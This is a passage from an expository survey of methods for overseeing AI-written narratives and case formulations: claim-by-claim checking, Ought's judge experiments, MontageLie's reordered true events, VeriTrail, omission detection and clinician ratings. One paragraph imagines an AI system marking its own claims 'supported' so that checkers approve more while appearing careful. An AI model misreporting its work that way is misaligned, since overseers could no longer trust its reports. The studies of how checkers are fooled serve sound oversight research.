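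Ought also tested two simpler versions, in which judges saw either the main claim alone or the claim with quotations but no subclaims. Altogether it collected 2,722 judgements. The full arguments averaged about four steps.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
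| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. With evidence, the judges did better than that and almost never accepted a false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought cared most about avoiding false acceptances, and an overseer of AI might too.

The extra level of subclaims may not have helped. The difference between 65% and 69% could easily be due to chance, since there were only 49 full arguments and the 95% confidence interval for the 69% figure runs from about 55% to 80%. Some judges of the full arguments also had more text to read.

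Even that interval is too optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. The rule that produced the 69% passed a step if nearly all the judges' estimates were above 23%. When Ought required the median estimate to be above 75%, only 55% of the verdicts were correct. Ought called the method "brittle" for this reason.

The choice of rule mattered so much because judges who saw the same evidence gave widely different probabilities to the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the expert knew the claim was false. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing oversight protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. People failed to do this even for short passages from film reviews, where the meaning was in the text.

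Rejecting an argument at its weakest step also means rejecting more sound arguments as they get longer. If judges wrongly fail 10% of sound steps, they would reject about 34% of sound arguments with four steps but 96% of those with thirty, which is roughly the length of the honest arguments in Barnes and Christiano's debates. The rule can also be too lenient, because the probabilities of steps that each pass a 50% threshold can still multiply to a very low number. For deeper arguments to improve accuracy, as Ought hoped, judges would have to make far fewer mistakes on each step.

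### How the judges went wrong

Under an intermediate decision rule, judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Ought examined each mistake and found that in eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited to see it spread, and judges accepted the argument. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected that pleasure to the politics. The second expert could not point out the missing connection, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review had no sentence about it.

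Claim 6 about Irene has the same structure. Her father read her reports aloud at dinner, and she now dreads mistakes, but no remark in the notes connects the two. A checker who sees both facts side by side may assume the connection without noticing. A rebuttal in the checker's own words ("nothing here shows that the dinners caused the belief") would help, and Ought recommended allowing such rebuttals.

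Other errors came from quotations that meant something different in context. One argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer was describing childish adults, one of whom had finished college, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review. Ought expressed the problem in probabilities:

probability of the claim, given the quotation > 0.6

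probability of the claim, given the quotation and the whole review < 0.1

A short extract would not allow the same correction. Irene's remark that she is waiting for people at work to find her out could mislead a checker who sees nothing else. It suggests that she deeply believes she is incompetent, but when read with the December scene, the new software and the missing clerk, it might be a reasonable worry about the next payroll error.

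Experts' mistakes in writing or arguing for true claims contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of those claims. In six cases the evidence was indirect. One reviewer praised a film by spending a paragraph on the small humiliations its heroine suffers before she snaps. The paragraph is clearly favourable, but no single sentence in it gives much information about the film's quality. Likewise, a therapist may correctly infer Irene's shame from her pauses, her jokes and the order in which she tells things, but have no quotation that would persuade someone who was not there.

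The task in this experiment was probably easier than checking a formulation. The experts were Ought employees who chose claims that suited short arguments and stayed close to the text. They could also use the whole review to establish the right answer, whereas Irene's entire file does not settle what caused her belief. But the judges worked under tight limits and had little training. Ought wanted to repeat the experiment with larger arguments and clearer instructions, but in its list of work on factored cognition, the next entry after this study is software for language models in 2022.

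### When an AI system divides the work

More recent experiments give people subtasks written by an AI model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model split each question into parts and answered them, and people supplied answers wherever the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined these answers into a final one. The experiment used 191 questions about which the model was least confident.

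Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone on questions about long texts, and 10 points higher on factual questions that require searching. It was no higher on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the model broke down the topic of a conversation instead of the question of whether one speaker was being deceptive. The samples were small, with at most 30 questions about long texts and about 30 on deception. Some of the gain may also have come from the model's own answers.

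The deception result fits claims 6 and 7 better than the long-text result does, because a model could likewise split these claims into facts about the dinners or the December scene and leave out the question of cause.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a similar method on a much larger set of questions, 3,957 in all, related to AI oversight. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. With subtasks from a model, their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. So people became more accurate mainly by agreeing with the model when it was right, and they corrected fewer of its errors. When they judged detailed plans for unsafe actions, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

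Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison does not prove the subtasks caused these changes. People had little left to do, which may partly explain the changes. On the questions about different cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

An AI system that writes a formulation could easily also divide it into claims and mark each one "supported by the notes". Checkers would probably then approve more claims than if they had started from the notes, while still looking busy and careful. An overseer could reduce this risk by hiding the system's verdicts until the checkers have recorded their own.

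## Experiments that check AI-written narratives claim by claim

An AI model can also do the checking. It splits a text into short statements, compares each one with a source and reports how many the source supports. Researchers now commonly measure the accuracy of long AI-written texts this way. The method is good at catching invented facts but much worse at catching a false story made up of true statements.

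### Atomic facts

An atomic fact is a short statement that conveys one piece of information. "Irene is 38 and runs the payroll" contains two. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which has a language model break AI-written biographies into atomic facts and check each one against Wikipedia. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, trace the idea to an older method of scoring summaries by their units of content. The score is an average:

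factual precision = supported facts / all facts in the text

If an account of Irene contains 20 atomic facts and the interview notes support 19, its precision is 0.95. Every fact has the same weight, so getting her age wrong lowers precision as much as inventing a childhood trauma.

A text can also score well by saying very little, so some researchers add a measure of recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses a common version, the number of supported facts divided by a target number, K, and capped at 1. This measure doesn't account for which facts are missing. If K is 8, an account with eight true but trivial facts about Irene's job scores 1, even if it leaves out the clerk whom the firm never replaced.

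The result also depends on how the model splits the text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, want each subclaim to make sense alone, follow from the original sentence and state something that evidence can settle. Together, the subclaims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence. In their tests, FActScore's method split each text into about 23 subclaims. A model they trained for the task produced about 8, which led to more accurate verdicts.

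Splitting claims more finely can leave almost nothing to check. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, give the example of "The String is a collection of poetry", which a model can split further into "String exists" and "String is a collection". They found that each checking model worked best at its own level of detail. The models they used are now old, but *ToolComp* similarly found that a reward model trained on verdicts on parts of steps did worse than one trained on verdicts on whole steps.

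### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a test called MontageLie to expose a weakness in this procedure (*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, 2025). They started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts, each paired with its source, and made false versions of the summaries in three steps.

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, broke each summary into a chronological list of events.
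2. The researchers shuffled the list.
3. The model wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time, as if each had happened after the ones before it.

In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version has her go out with John first, so that this seems to provoke the violence. Human checkers looked at 200 false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

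The researchers then measured how well different methods could tell true summaries from false ones. The score is the percentage of times a method rates a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50. The easiest false summaries have 80% to 90% of their pairs of events in the wrong order, and the hardest have 5% to 15%. All three methods in the table use GPT-4o mini.

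| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Judging the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore (also checks order) | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The false summary wrongly places Amy's outing before Mike's violence, but the model lost that claim when it split the text into atomic facts, so even perfect checking of those facts could not have caught the error. The same model did better when it judged the whole text, though it would still have ranked a false summary above a true one more than a third of the time.

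Four true statements about Irene can mislead in the same way:

> The firm changed its payroll software. Irene stopped asking colleagues for help. She underpaid forty staff. Her manager went over the error in front of the whole team.

A reader would probably conclude that Irene made the mistake because she would not ask anyone how the new software worked. Her reluctance to ask would then look like an old habit and make a lifelong belief in her own incompetence more plausible. But according to the notes, she stopped asking for help only after Christmas, when the error and the scene with her manager had already happened. The passage still has a factual precision of 1, because the notes support all four of its statements.

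### Checking the order as well

Zheng and colleagues proposed a repair, DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions such as a person's age or job. A model checks all of them against the source. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary, and compares the two orders. If α is the share of facts that are events, then:

order score = 1 − share of event pairs in the wrong order

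DoveScore = α × share of events that are correct × order score + (1 − α) × share of descriptions that are correct

In the passage about Irene, her reluctance to ask for help should come last, but it appears earlier, so two of the six pairs of events are in the wrong order and the order score is 0.67. The passage contains no descriptions, so its DoveScore is also 0.67. If the therapist adds four true descriptions (her age, her job, her employer and her older sister), the DoveScore rises to 0.83, although the story is just as misleading. An overseer should look at the order score separately, or reject any text that puts an important pair in the wrong order.

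DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points, but it beat the whole-text judge by only about one point and did worse at the hardest level. This is a modest result for a method designed to catch the fault that MontageLie contains. Part of the reason may be how DoveScore counts errors. In a story with ten events, swapping two neighbouring events puts only one of 45 pairs in the wrong order and lowers the order score by about 2%, yet the swap can reverse who provoked whom. Such a small penalty is easily lost among the model's other mistakes. Unlike a single score for the whole text, though, DoveScore shows which events are out of order.

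### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun MontageLie with the models of 2026. The closest recent test is *LongNovel* (2026), which asks models to find eight types of error, including false order and false causes, in summaries of novels and chapters. Half the summaries contain errors. For texts of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), DeepSeek-v4-flash judged about 83% of the summaries correctly, GPT-5.2 about 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 67%. All three clearly did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the figures combine all eight types of error, and a changed name or number may be easier to spot than a false cause.

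*LongNovel* also compares judging a whole summary with judging it in segments, each matched to the most similar part of the novel. A summary passes only if every segment passes. For the 100,000-token texts, GPT-5.2 scored 75% with segments and 74% without, a difference well within chance. DeepSeek-v3, a weaker model, fell from 67% without segments to 50% with them. The researchers attribute the drop to the number of separate decisions, each of which gives a weak model another chance to make a mistake. Better models lose less accuracy when they check step by step, but in this test they did not clearly do better that way than when they judged the whole summary.

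Newer models can still draw false conclusions from true material, at least when it is visual. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected and arranged genuine stills from videos to suggest something that had not happened. For instance, stills of residents waiting and a rescue boat leaving may suggest that the crew abandoned the residents if stills of the evacuation are left out. Six commercial models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, accepted the false claim 62% of the time on average. When they were shown stills sampled from the full video, they accepted it 7.6% of the time with the stills in order and 7.9% with them shuffled.

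Shuffling a fairly complete set of images therefore did almost no harm. Most of the effect probably came from what the chosen sets left out, although the researchers also chose the order of those sets. Results may differ for text because, unlike a still image, it can mark order or cause with words like "then" or "because". Still, the result is a reason to worry at least as much about missing facts as about reordered ones.

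### Evidence matched to each subclaim

The accuracy of a check also depends on what the checker reads alongside each subclaim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during news events. A model split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims. People then labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news reports that justified the label.

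Another model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether each whole rumour was true, excluding those whose truth was never settled. After every subclaim, one arrangement gave it all the evidence again, and the other gave it only the sentences that people had matched to that subclaim. The researchers also varied the labels. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a judge identifies both true and false rumours with few wrong verdicts. The model scored 0.564 when the rumours were not split into subclaims.

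| Labels on the subclaims | All evidence repeated | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from people | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Labels predicted by a graph network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

Splitting helped most when the model had matched evidence and correct labels. With correct labels but repeated evidence, the gain over no splitting was small enough to be due to chance. Predicted labels with repeated evidence made the judgements much worse. Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on two other collections of claims, with repeated evidence and no labels. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and barely changed on the other.

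Even the best score is low for a model that was given the correct verdicts on the subclaims. Either it combined the verdicts badly, or they were not enough to determine whether the rumour was true. Someone with correct verdicts on Irene's eight claims would face both problems when deciding whether the claims explain her difficulties.

Matching evidence is harder for an inferential claim such as claim 4, that Irene believes she is incompetent. Someone would probably match it with the three observations that support it and leave out the remarks about the software and the missing clerk, which seem to be about something else. A checker given only the matched passages would never see the evidence for the rival explanation, so the choice of passages can determine the verdict.

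### Why abstaining did less damage

The two sources of predicted labels made different kinds of mistake. Qwen was more accurate overall than the graph network, a smaller model that represents posts and news reports as linked points (F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.46). The graph network labelled 35% of subclaims "unverified", more than twice Qwen's rate. With matched evidence, its labels still led to almost the same final score as Qwen's (0.584 compared with 0.596). Results with the graph network's labels varied considerably between runs, so neither source was clearly better.

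A wrong label does more damage than an abstention because the model that makes the final judgement uses the label as evidence. Suppose a true rumour has three subclaims and the evidence for the third is unclear. If the labeller marks the third one false, the final model has strong evidence against the rumour. If the labeller marks it unverified, the final model can still rely on the other two and assess the evidence for the third. The published percentages imply that Qwen labelled about 58 of the 240 test subclaims false, and only 16 of those labels were correct. The graph network labelled about 13 false, and two of those labels were correct.

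Abstaining also has a drawback. Those figures imply that the graph network missed nearly all of the roughly 51 false subclaims in the test set, so an overseer who wants to catch false claims cannot treat "unverified" as a pass. The benefit of abstaining depends on how the overseer combines the verdicts. Magomere and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, accept a sentence only if every subclaim has support, so abstaining on a true subclaim gets the sentence rejected, just as wrongly calling it false would. A checker of Irene's formulation should be free to answer "the notes do not settle this" for claim 6, but the overseer then has to decide whether the treatment plan needs claim 6.

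### Tracing a claim back to its source

AI systems often summarise long records in stages. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries until only one was left. People could judge each small summary without reading the whole book, which made the method an early test of supervising AI by breaking a task into smaller parts. But an error at one stage can pass into every later one, and later stages cannot recover a detail that the first summary omits.

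VeriTrail, a method from Microsoft Research (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), works backwards from the final text through the intermediate summaries to find where an unsupported claim came from.

1. A model splits the final text into claims.
2. For each claim, it looks at the texts that went directly into the final one and selects sentences that strongly suggest the claim is true or false.
3. It decides whether these texts fully support the claim.
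4. It repeats the search one stage further back, until it reaches the original source or finds the claim unsupported several times in a row.

If the model finds support at one stage but none further back, the error probably entered at the earliest stage that supports the claim. Suppose an AI system summarises Irene's weekly sessions month by month and then writes a formulation from the monthly summaries. Both the formulation and the April summary say she has believed since childhood that she is incompetent. But in the April sessions she said only that she keeps waiting for people at work to find her out. VeriTrail would trace the error to the April summary, where a remark about work became a lifelong belief.

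Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on news articles. Its F1 score on the books was 84.5 out of 100, compared with 69.6 for a method that retrieved the most similar passages for each claim and 61.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it read the whole book. VeriTrail's lead over the retrieval method was smaller on the news articles, at 79.5 to 75.1. The models in these tests are no longer current, and newer ones may be better at reading a whole book.

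An overseer can make VeriTrail stricter by having it stop the first time it finds a claim unsupported, instead of after three such findings in a row. When it needed three in a row, it caught 71% of the unsupported claims about books, and 76% of the claims it flagged were really unsupported. The stricter setting caught 86%, but more than half of the claims it flagged were in fact supported. That setting suits an overseer who has enough people to recheck every flagged claim.

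VeriTrail checks each claim separately, so it has the same weakness as FActScore. It would find support in the notes for all four statements in the reordered passage about Irene. It also starts from the final text, so it cannot trace a fact that the text omits.

### Omission and emphasis

Recent studies suggest that AI summaries often leave out important facts. *OmitEHR* (2026) examined AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Its detector learned from clinicians' older summaries which sentences in a record tend to matter, then looked for sentences of that kind missing from the AI summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 medically meaningful omissions per summary. An omission counted if either clinician confirmed it, so the figure would probably be lower if both had to agree.

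Research summaries have similar gaps. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts reviewed AI answers to questions about scientific papers. All ten noticed incomplete answers before the researchers suggested any error types. Some answers missed a paper's main point or left out a section, and some that were meant to combine several papers left one out. One answer omitted the limitation that caused all the other computational problems under discussion. The missing clerk could be this kind of omission.

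*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact, unlike an invented one, leaves no words in the summary to check. Its method therefore replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall a lot if the summary expresses the fact and hardly change if the summary omits it. In Irene's case, a researcher could alter the notes to say that the firm replaced the second clerk within a week. If the formulation remained just as likely, it probably did not use the staffing problem.

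Both methods still need a way to decide which omissions matter. *COVERAGE-TRACE* tests one chosen fact at a time, so somebody must first suspect that the clerk is important. *OmitEHR* learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries, which works well if those summaries were good. If therapists habitually leave out working conditions, a detector trained on their formulations will learn to treat working conditions as unimportant.

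Emphasis can mislead even when nothing is missing. A formulation might spend ten sentences on the dinners with Irene's father and half a sentence on the clerk. Atomic checking would not penalise this, and the extra true claims would raise the average if another claim were false. Experiments on emphasis are harder to find than experiments on omission, probably partly because judging how much space the clerk deserves requires first deciding how much the staffing problem contributed to Irene's difficulties.

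### Adding subclaims about order, cause and omission

An obvious remedy is to add subclaims for whatever the splitting loses. Magomere and colleagues do part of this. Their model lists the causal and temporal relations in each sentence before dividing it, so that "she checks because she feels incompetent" keeps its "because". But the model is given only two sentences on either side, and the reordered passage about Irene contains no "because". To catch that kind of error, the model would have to write down what a reader is likely to infer from the whole text.

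The remedy works well for claims about the order of events. The passage implies that Irene stopped asking for help before she made the payroll error, and a checker with the notes can reject that in a minute. The number of subclaims also stays manageable. A story with 30 events contains 435 pairs of events, but a checker needs only 29 comparisons to confirm the order, because the whole order is right if each event came before the next. The remedy does not work for events without dates. The notes do not record when Irene first believed she was incompetent, so nobody can confirm that the belief followed the dinners.

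Subclaims about cause are easy to write but hard to judge. Claims 6 to 8 already state the causal links in Irene's formulation, but for claim 6 no remark in the notes connects the dinners to the belief. One could reject any link that the source does not directly establish. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with rumours from six news events. For example, posts might report that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died, and a model would conclude that he was the first victim.

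Twelve of the 14 models, most of them small or old, accepted such rumours more than 65% of the time. That figure may overstate the problem, because the task was to judge whether the posts supported the rumour, and in some cases the posts came close to stating it. Hu and colleagues added a monitor that warned a model when posts promoted a conclusion but no single post established it. With the warning and the option to answer "uncertain", the share of correct decisions rose by 6 to 29 percentage points for four models. Some of that gain may have come from the models answering "uncertain" more often.

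The monitor found a post that directly established the conclusion for 6% of the rumours and only 39% of the true claims. It cannot recognise support that comes from several posts combined, such as two altitude readings that together show a plane was falling fast. A rule that requires direct support would likewise reject claim 6 whether or not it is true, along with most of what makes a formulation an explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better monitor would check how the pieces of evidence combine. Anyone can repeat that calculation for the plane, but for Irene's father the check requires a judgement on which there is little evidence that clinicians agree.

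Omissions are even harder to check, because the account has no sentence about the omitted fact to split into subclaims. An overseer could add the subclaim "the account leaves out nothing that would change the explanation", but checking it means reading all the notes with other explanations in mind. Dividing that work by fact helps only a little. A checker who asked whether each unused fact would change the story would consider the new software and the missing clerk separately, and either might look minor alone. A reader is more likely to see their importance when considering them together, as two reasons why a competent clerk might make a serious mistake in December.

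## AI-written case formulations and the reasoning stated for them

Psychologists already use AI systems to draft case formulations, as Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) note in a report for a division of the American Psychological Association. Researchers have started to test such formulations, mostly by having clinicians score them. Most of the models tested are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. The tests are still informative about how to recognise a correct formulation, a problem that better models do not solve.

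### Clinicians as judges

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, recruited ten adults with recurring relationship problems. Each answered 20 questions at length, and GPT-4 wrote a psychodynamic report from the answers. For every participant, six of the questions were about their parents, so the input itself favored explanations like claim 6.

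Seven professors of psychiatry read the answers and the reports without knowing that an AI system had written the reports. They most often judged the formulation about as good as the one they had inferred themselves. But they never wrote theirs down, so each professor was comparing the report with an impression that the report may have influenced. The researchers then told them that GPT-4 had written the reports and asked how many clear errors a report contained. Although the professors had all read the same ten reports, their answers ranged from 0.1 to 5 errors per report.

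*Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* describes a test in which GPT-4o formulated two cases from transcripts of the first three sessions. Supervisors scored the formulations without knowing who or what had written them. The average scores out of 5, with 3 as the pass mark, were 3.42 for coherence, 3.25 for comprehensiveness, 3.00 for specificity and 2.92 for complexity. The researchers generated three formulations from each prompt and submitted only the best, so the scores overstate what a clinic would get from a single run. They report that coherence was significantly above the pass mark (p = 0.01), but their test statistic of 1.82, from about a dozen ratings, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

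The supervisors found the formulations well organised but superficial and formulaic. Five novice counsellors, who knew they were reading AI output, were more impressed and gave them 4.2 for coherence, comprehensiveness and complexity. Less experienced checkers, whom an overseer might hire to save money, may therefore give higher marks to much the same work.

Good organisation can also hide a conceptual mistake. In *Evaluating strengths, limitations, and future directions of ChatGPT in psychological analysis*, Buattini and Barjami (2026) had ChatGPT-4 apply an Italian formulation model to interviews with ten people who had no reported psychological disorder. ChatGPT-4 used the right terms and a consistent structure, but had trouble telling emotional vulnerabilities from the strategies people use to cope with them. In Irene's case, that would mean confusing her fear of being found out with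 the checking she does to control that fear.

### Building the explanation in stages

Some researchers have the model build a diagram in separate steps so that an overseer can inspect the intermediate results. Ong and colleagues did this with transcripts of 77 therapy sessions from six clients.

1. A model picked out remarks that mattered clinically and sorted them into categories such as thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
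2. It grouped the remarks into themes.
3. Three models voted on whether each theme influenced each of the others, and in which direction.

Ong and colleagues had an answer key only for the first stage, where two people had labelled each of 8,028 remarks. The model found more than 90% of the relevant remarks. The two labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 for relevance and 0.55 for the categories. The researchers could not create a key for the later stages, so they relied on ratings. Agreement on whether the themes were trustworthy, which included how completely they covered the remarks, ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.28.

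In the third stage, raters compared three networks that contained the same themes but different links. They agreed fairly well on which network was clearest (kappa 0.61), less on which had the best connections (0.40) and hardly at all on which gave the most insight into the client (0.10). Ong and colleagues reply that a network might help clinicians who interpret it differently, so its effect on treatment matters more than whether raters agree. That is a fair defence of a tool for prompting ideas, but it does not help an overseer who has to accept or reject a particular link.

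In *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on 46 intake sessions. A small model, Llama-3 8B, listed the factors under four of the five Ps, leaving out protective factors. For each possible pair of factors from different categories, it then answered a separate true-or-false question about whether one caused the other. Decomposing integrative claims in this way produced too many of them. The model's diagrams contained an average of 1.06 triangles, in which three factors are all linked to one another, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 in the clinicians' diagrams. Ong and colleagues also found that their system drew too many links, even if each was plausible.

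Asking about one pair at a time makes this likely. Suppose Irene's father shaped her belief and the belief makes her check the payroll. A model that considers only the father and the checking may reasonably answer "true", because one leads to the other through the belief. The diagram then gains a redundant direct arrow. Outright mistakes also accumulate. Ten factors allow 90 possible arrows. If nine are correct, a model that accepts all of them and 10% of the other 81 will draw about 17 arrows, and nearly half will be wrong.

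Clinicians who did not know where these diagrams came from gave them moderate average scores, about 3.2 to 3.6 out of 5. Agreement between the clinicians was close to chance, with kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.07. Kappa can be low when most scores fall in the middle of the scale, but with agreement this low, the averages are a poor guide to the quality of any one diagram.

### Starting from a known structure

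Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, reversed the task with FORMA, a system that starts with an explanation and writes a description of an invented patient to fit it. FORMA uses a cognitive theory of post-traumatic stress disorder with five components: the trauma memory, triggers, negative beliefs, a sense of current threat, and unhelpful ways of coping. There are 20 possible causal links between them. For each of 500 invented people, the researchers selected components and links at random, and a model wrote a case description of 500 to 700 words. The same model then checked that the text included every specified link and inserted a sentence for any missing link.

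Eleven models each described all 500 people three times: once from the full specification, once from the person's symptoms and thoughts without the links, and once from basic details such as age and type of trauma. This gave 16,500 descriptions. A different model then read 330 of them, without seeing the specifications, and judged which of the 20 links each description contained.

| Description written from | Specified links judged present | Other links judged present |
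|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 75% | 35% |
| Symptoms and thoughts, no links | 34% | 31% |
| Basic details only | 30% | 30% |

The specification clearly affected the text, but even with full specifications, a third of the links that the reading model found were not supposed to be there. Either the writing models had added them or the reading model had inferred them because the theory predicts them. The reading model found the link from triggers to a sense of threat in every description that was meant to contain it, but more than half of its detections of that link were wrong.

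An error rate like this can be calculated only because there is a right answer to check against. Anyone can compare a FORMA description with its specification to check for a link from beliefs to avoidance. Irene has no such specification, so a checker can confirm that her formulation contains a link from her father to her belief but cannot look up whether that link belongs there.

FORMA could still help an overseer test an AI system before trusting it with real patients. The system would read invented cases and try to recover the links that produced them. It would need to do well on this test, but that would not be enough, because FORMA's descriptions often state the causes outright, with phrases such as "because she was certain the world was dangerous". Real patients seldom explain their difficulties this way, and those difficulties need not follow one theory.

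Oren and colleagues also asked 100 licensed clinicians to judge some of the descriptions. The clinicians thought people had written 85% of those based on full specifications, compared with 22% of those based on basic details. A causal structure evidently made the cases more convincing, even though the patients were fictional and the researchers had chosen the causes at random.

### Agreement with clinicians and other models

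Gupta and colleagues measured how similar the diagrams were in shape. The clinicians averaged 0.45 with each other, and the model averaged 0.38 and 0.43 with them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model falls within the normal variation among clinicians, but that depends on which clinicians it is compared with. In one half of the sessions, the model was closer to both clinicians (0.40 and 0.46) than they were to each other (0.37). In the other half, where a different pair worked, the clinicians were much closer to each other (0.53) than the model was to either of them (0.36 and 0.40).

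The measure also ignores what the factors are, so two diagrams could match in shape but explain the patient differently. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the wording of the links as well, and the model did almost as well as the clinicians. They compared only diagrams of the same session, without the mismatched pairs that psychodynamic researchers used, so some of the similarity may come from vocabulary that suits any anxious patient.

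*Investigating the Capability of Large Language Models to Identify Causal Relations* compares diagrams that a model and clinicians made from 20 fictitious case studies. Their factors matched closely, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1. For the causal links, the researchers divided the number of links in both diagrams by the number in either. The average was 0.5, well above the 0.11 for random sets of links. If each diagram had 12 links, a score of 0.5 would mean that they shared eight and that each had four the other lacked.

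Studies that directly measure whether a model repeats its own formulation are hard to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's reports can vary each time. The nearest large study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), concerns treatment advice. It collected recommendations from 41 models and had 29 of them rate lists of possible treatments for the same cases. The models mostly recommended what they rated well. But when asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often suggested options they themselves rated negatively, usually with conditions attached. The form of a question can therefore change a model's answer about the same patient.

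Even perfect repetition would show only that a model is stable. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a formulation is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. In FORMA, different models described the same invented person more similarly when they had the full specification, so their agreement came from sharing the right answer. Models that instead shared a textbook assumption about critical fathers would agree just as well in their formulations of Irene.

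### Grading by a list of criteria

One alternative to an overall score is to list in advance what a good answer should contain. Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this for medical advice with HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

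Unlike splitting a finished text into claims, this approach can detect omissions. If an expert reads Irene's notes and writes the criterion "mentions that the firm did not replace the second clerk", a formulation that leaves out the clerk will lose points. The expert still has to think of the clerk, but does so before reading a persuasive story about Irene's father.

Lists are less suited to assessing integration. Suppose a formulation earns five points each for mentioning Irene's checking, her belief and the missing clerk. Three unconnected sentences would get full marks without explaining how these combined to cause the problem. The expert could add "explains how the workload and the belief combined to cause the problem", but a grader would then have to judge the connection, which the list was supposed to make simpler.

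In *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, Abbas, Fosker and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 and 20 British trainee psychiatrists formulate three invented cases. One consultant scored the formulations without knowing their source, using a scale with 12 items for content and six for integration. The trainees scored 8.3 points higher out of 36, and 6.3 of those points came from content. They also scored about 2 points higher out of 12 on integration. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is sizable and the study included only nine AI formulations, so there is too little evidence for Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that the AI system integrated information as well as the trainees did.

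The scale gives full marks to an item that is clear, relevant and plausible. In the example Abbas and colleagues print, ChatGPT traced a man's low self-esteem to a critical and distant father. A reader can find that explanation plausible without being able to tell whether it is true.

A checklist of elements can even rank formulations in the opposite order from an overall judgement. Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, compared a family therapist's formulations with those from four versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 25 invented cases of parenting stress. Some versions received research findings, a prompt to personalise the text, or both. Another psychologist rated each formulation and recorded which of 18 elements it contained. The last column below is the sum of the published averages for those elements.

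| Writer | Consistency (out of 7) | Completeness (out of 7) | Elements present (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, basic prompt | 5.36 | 4.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude, personalised | 5.72 | 5.28 | 3.3 |
| Claude, research findings | 5.64 | 6.12 | 3.6 |
| Claude, both | 5.80 | 5.92 | 3.5 |
| Human expert | 6.20 | 4.32 | 3.1 |

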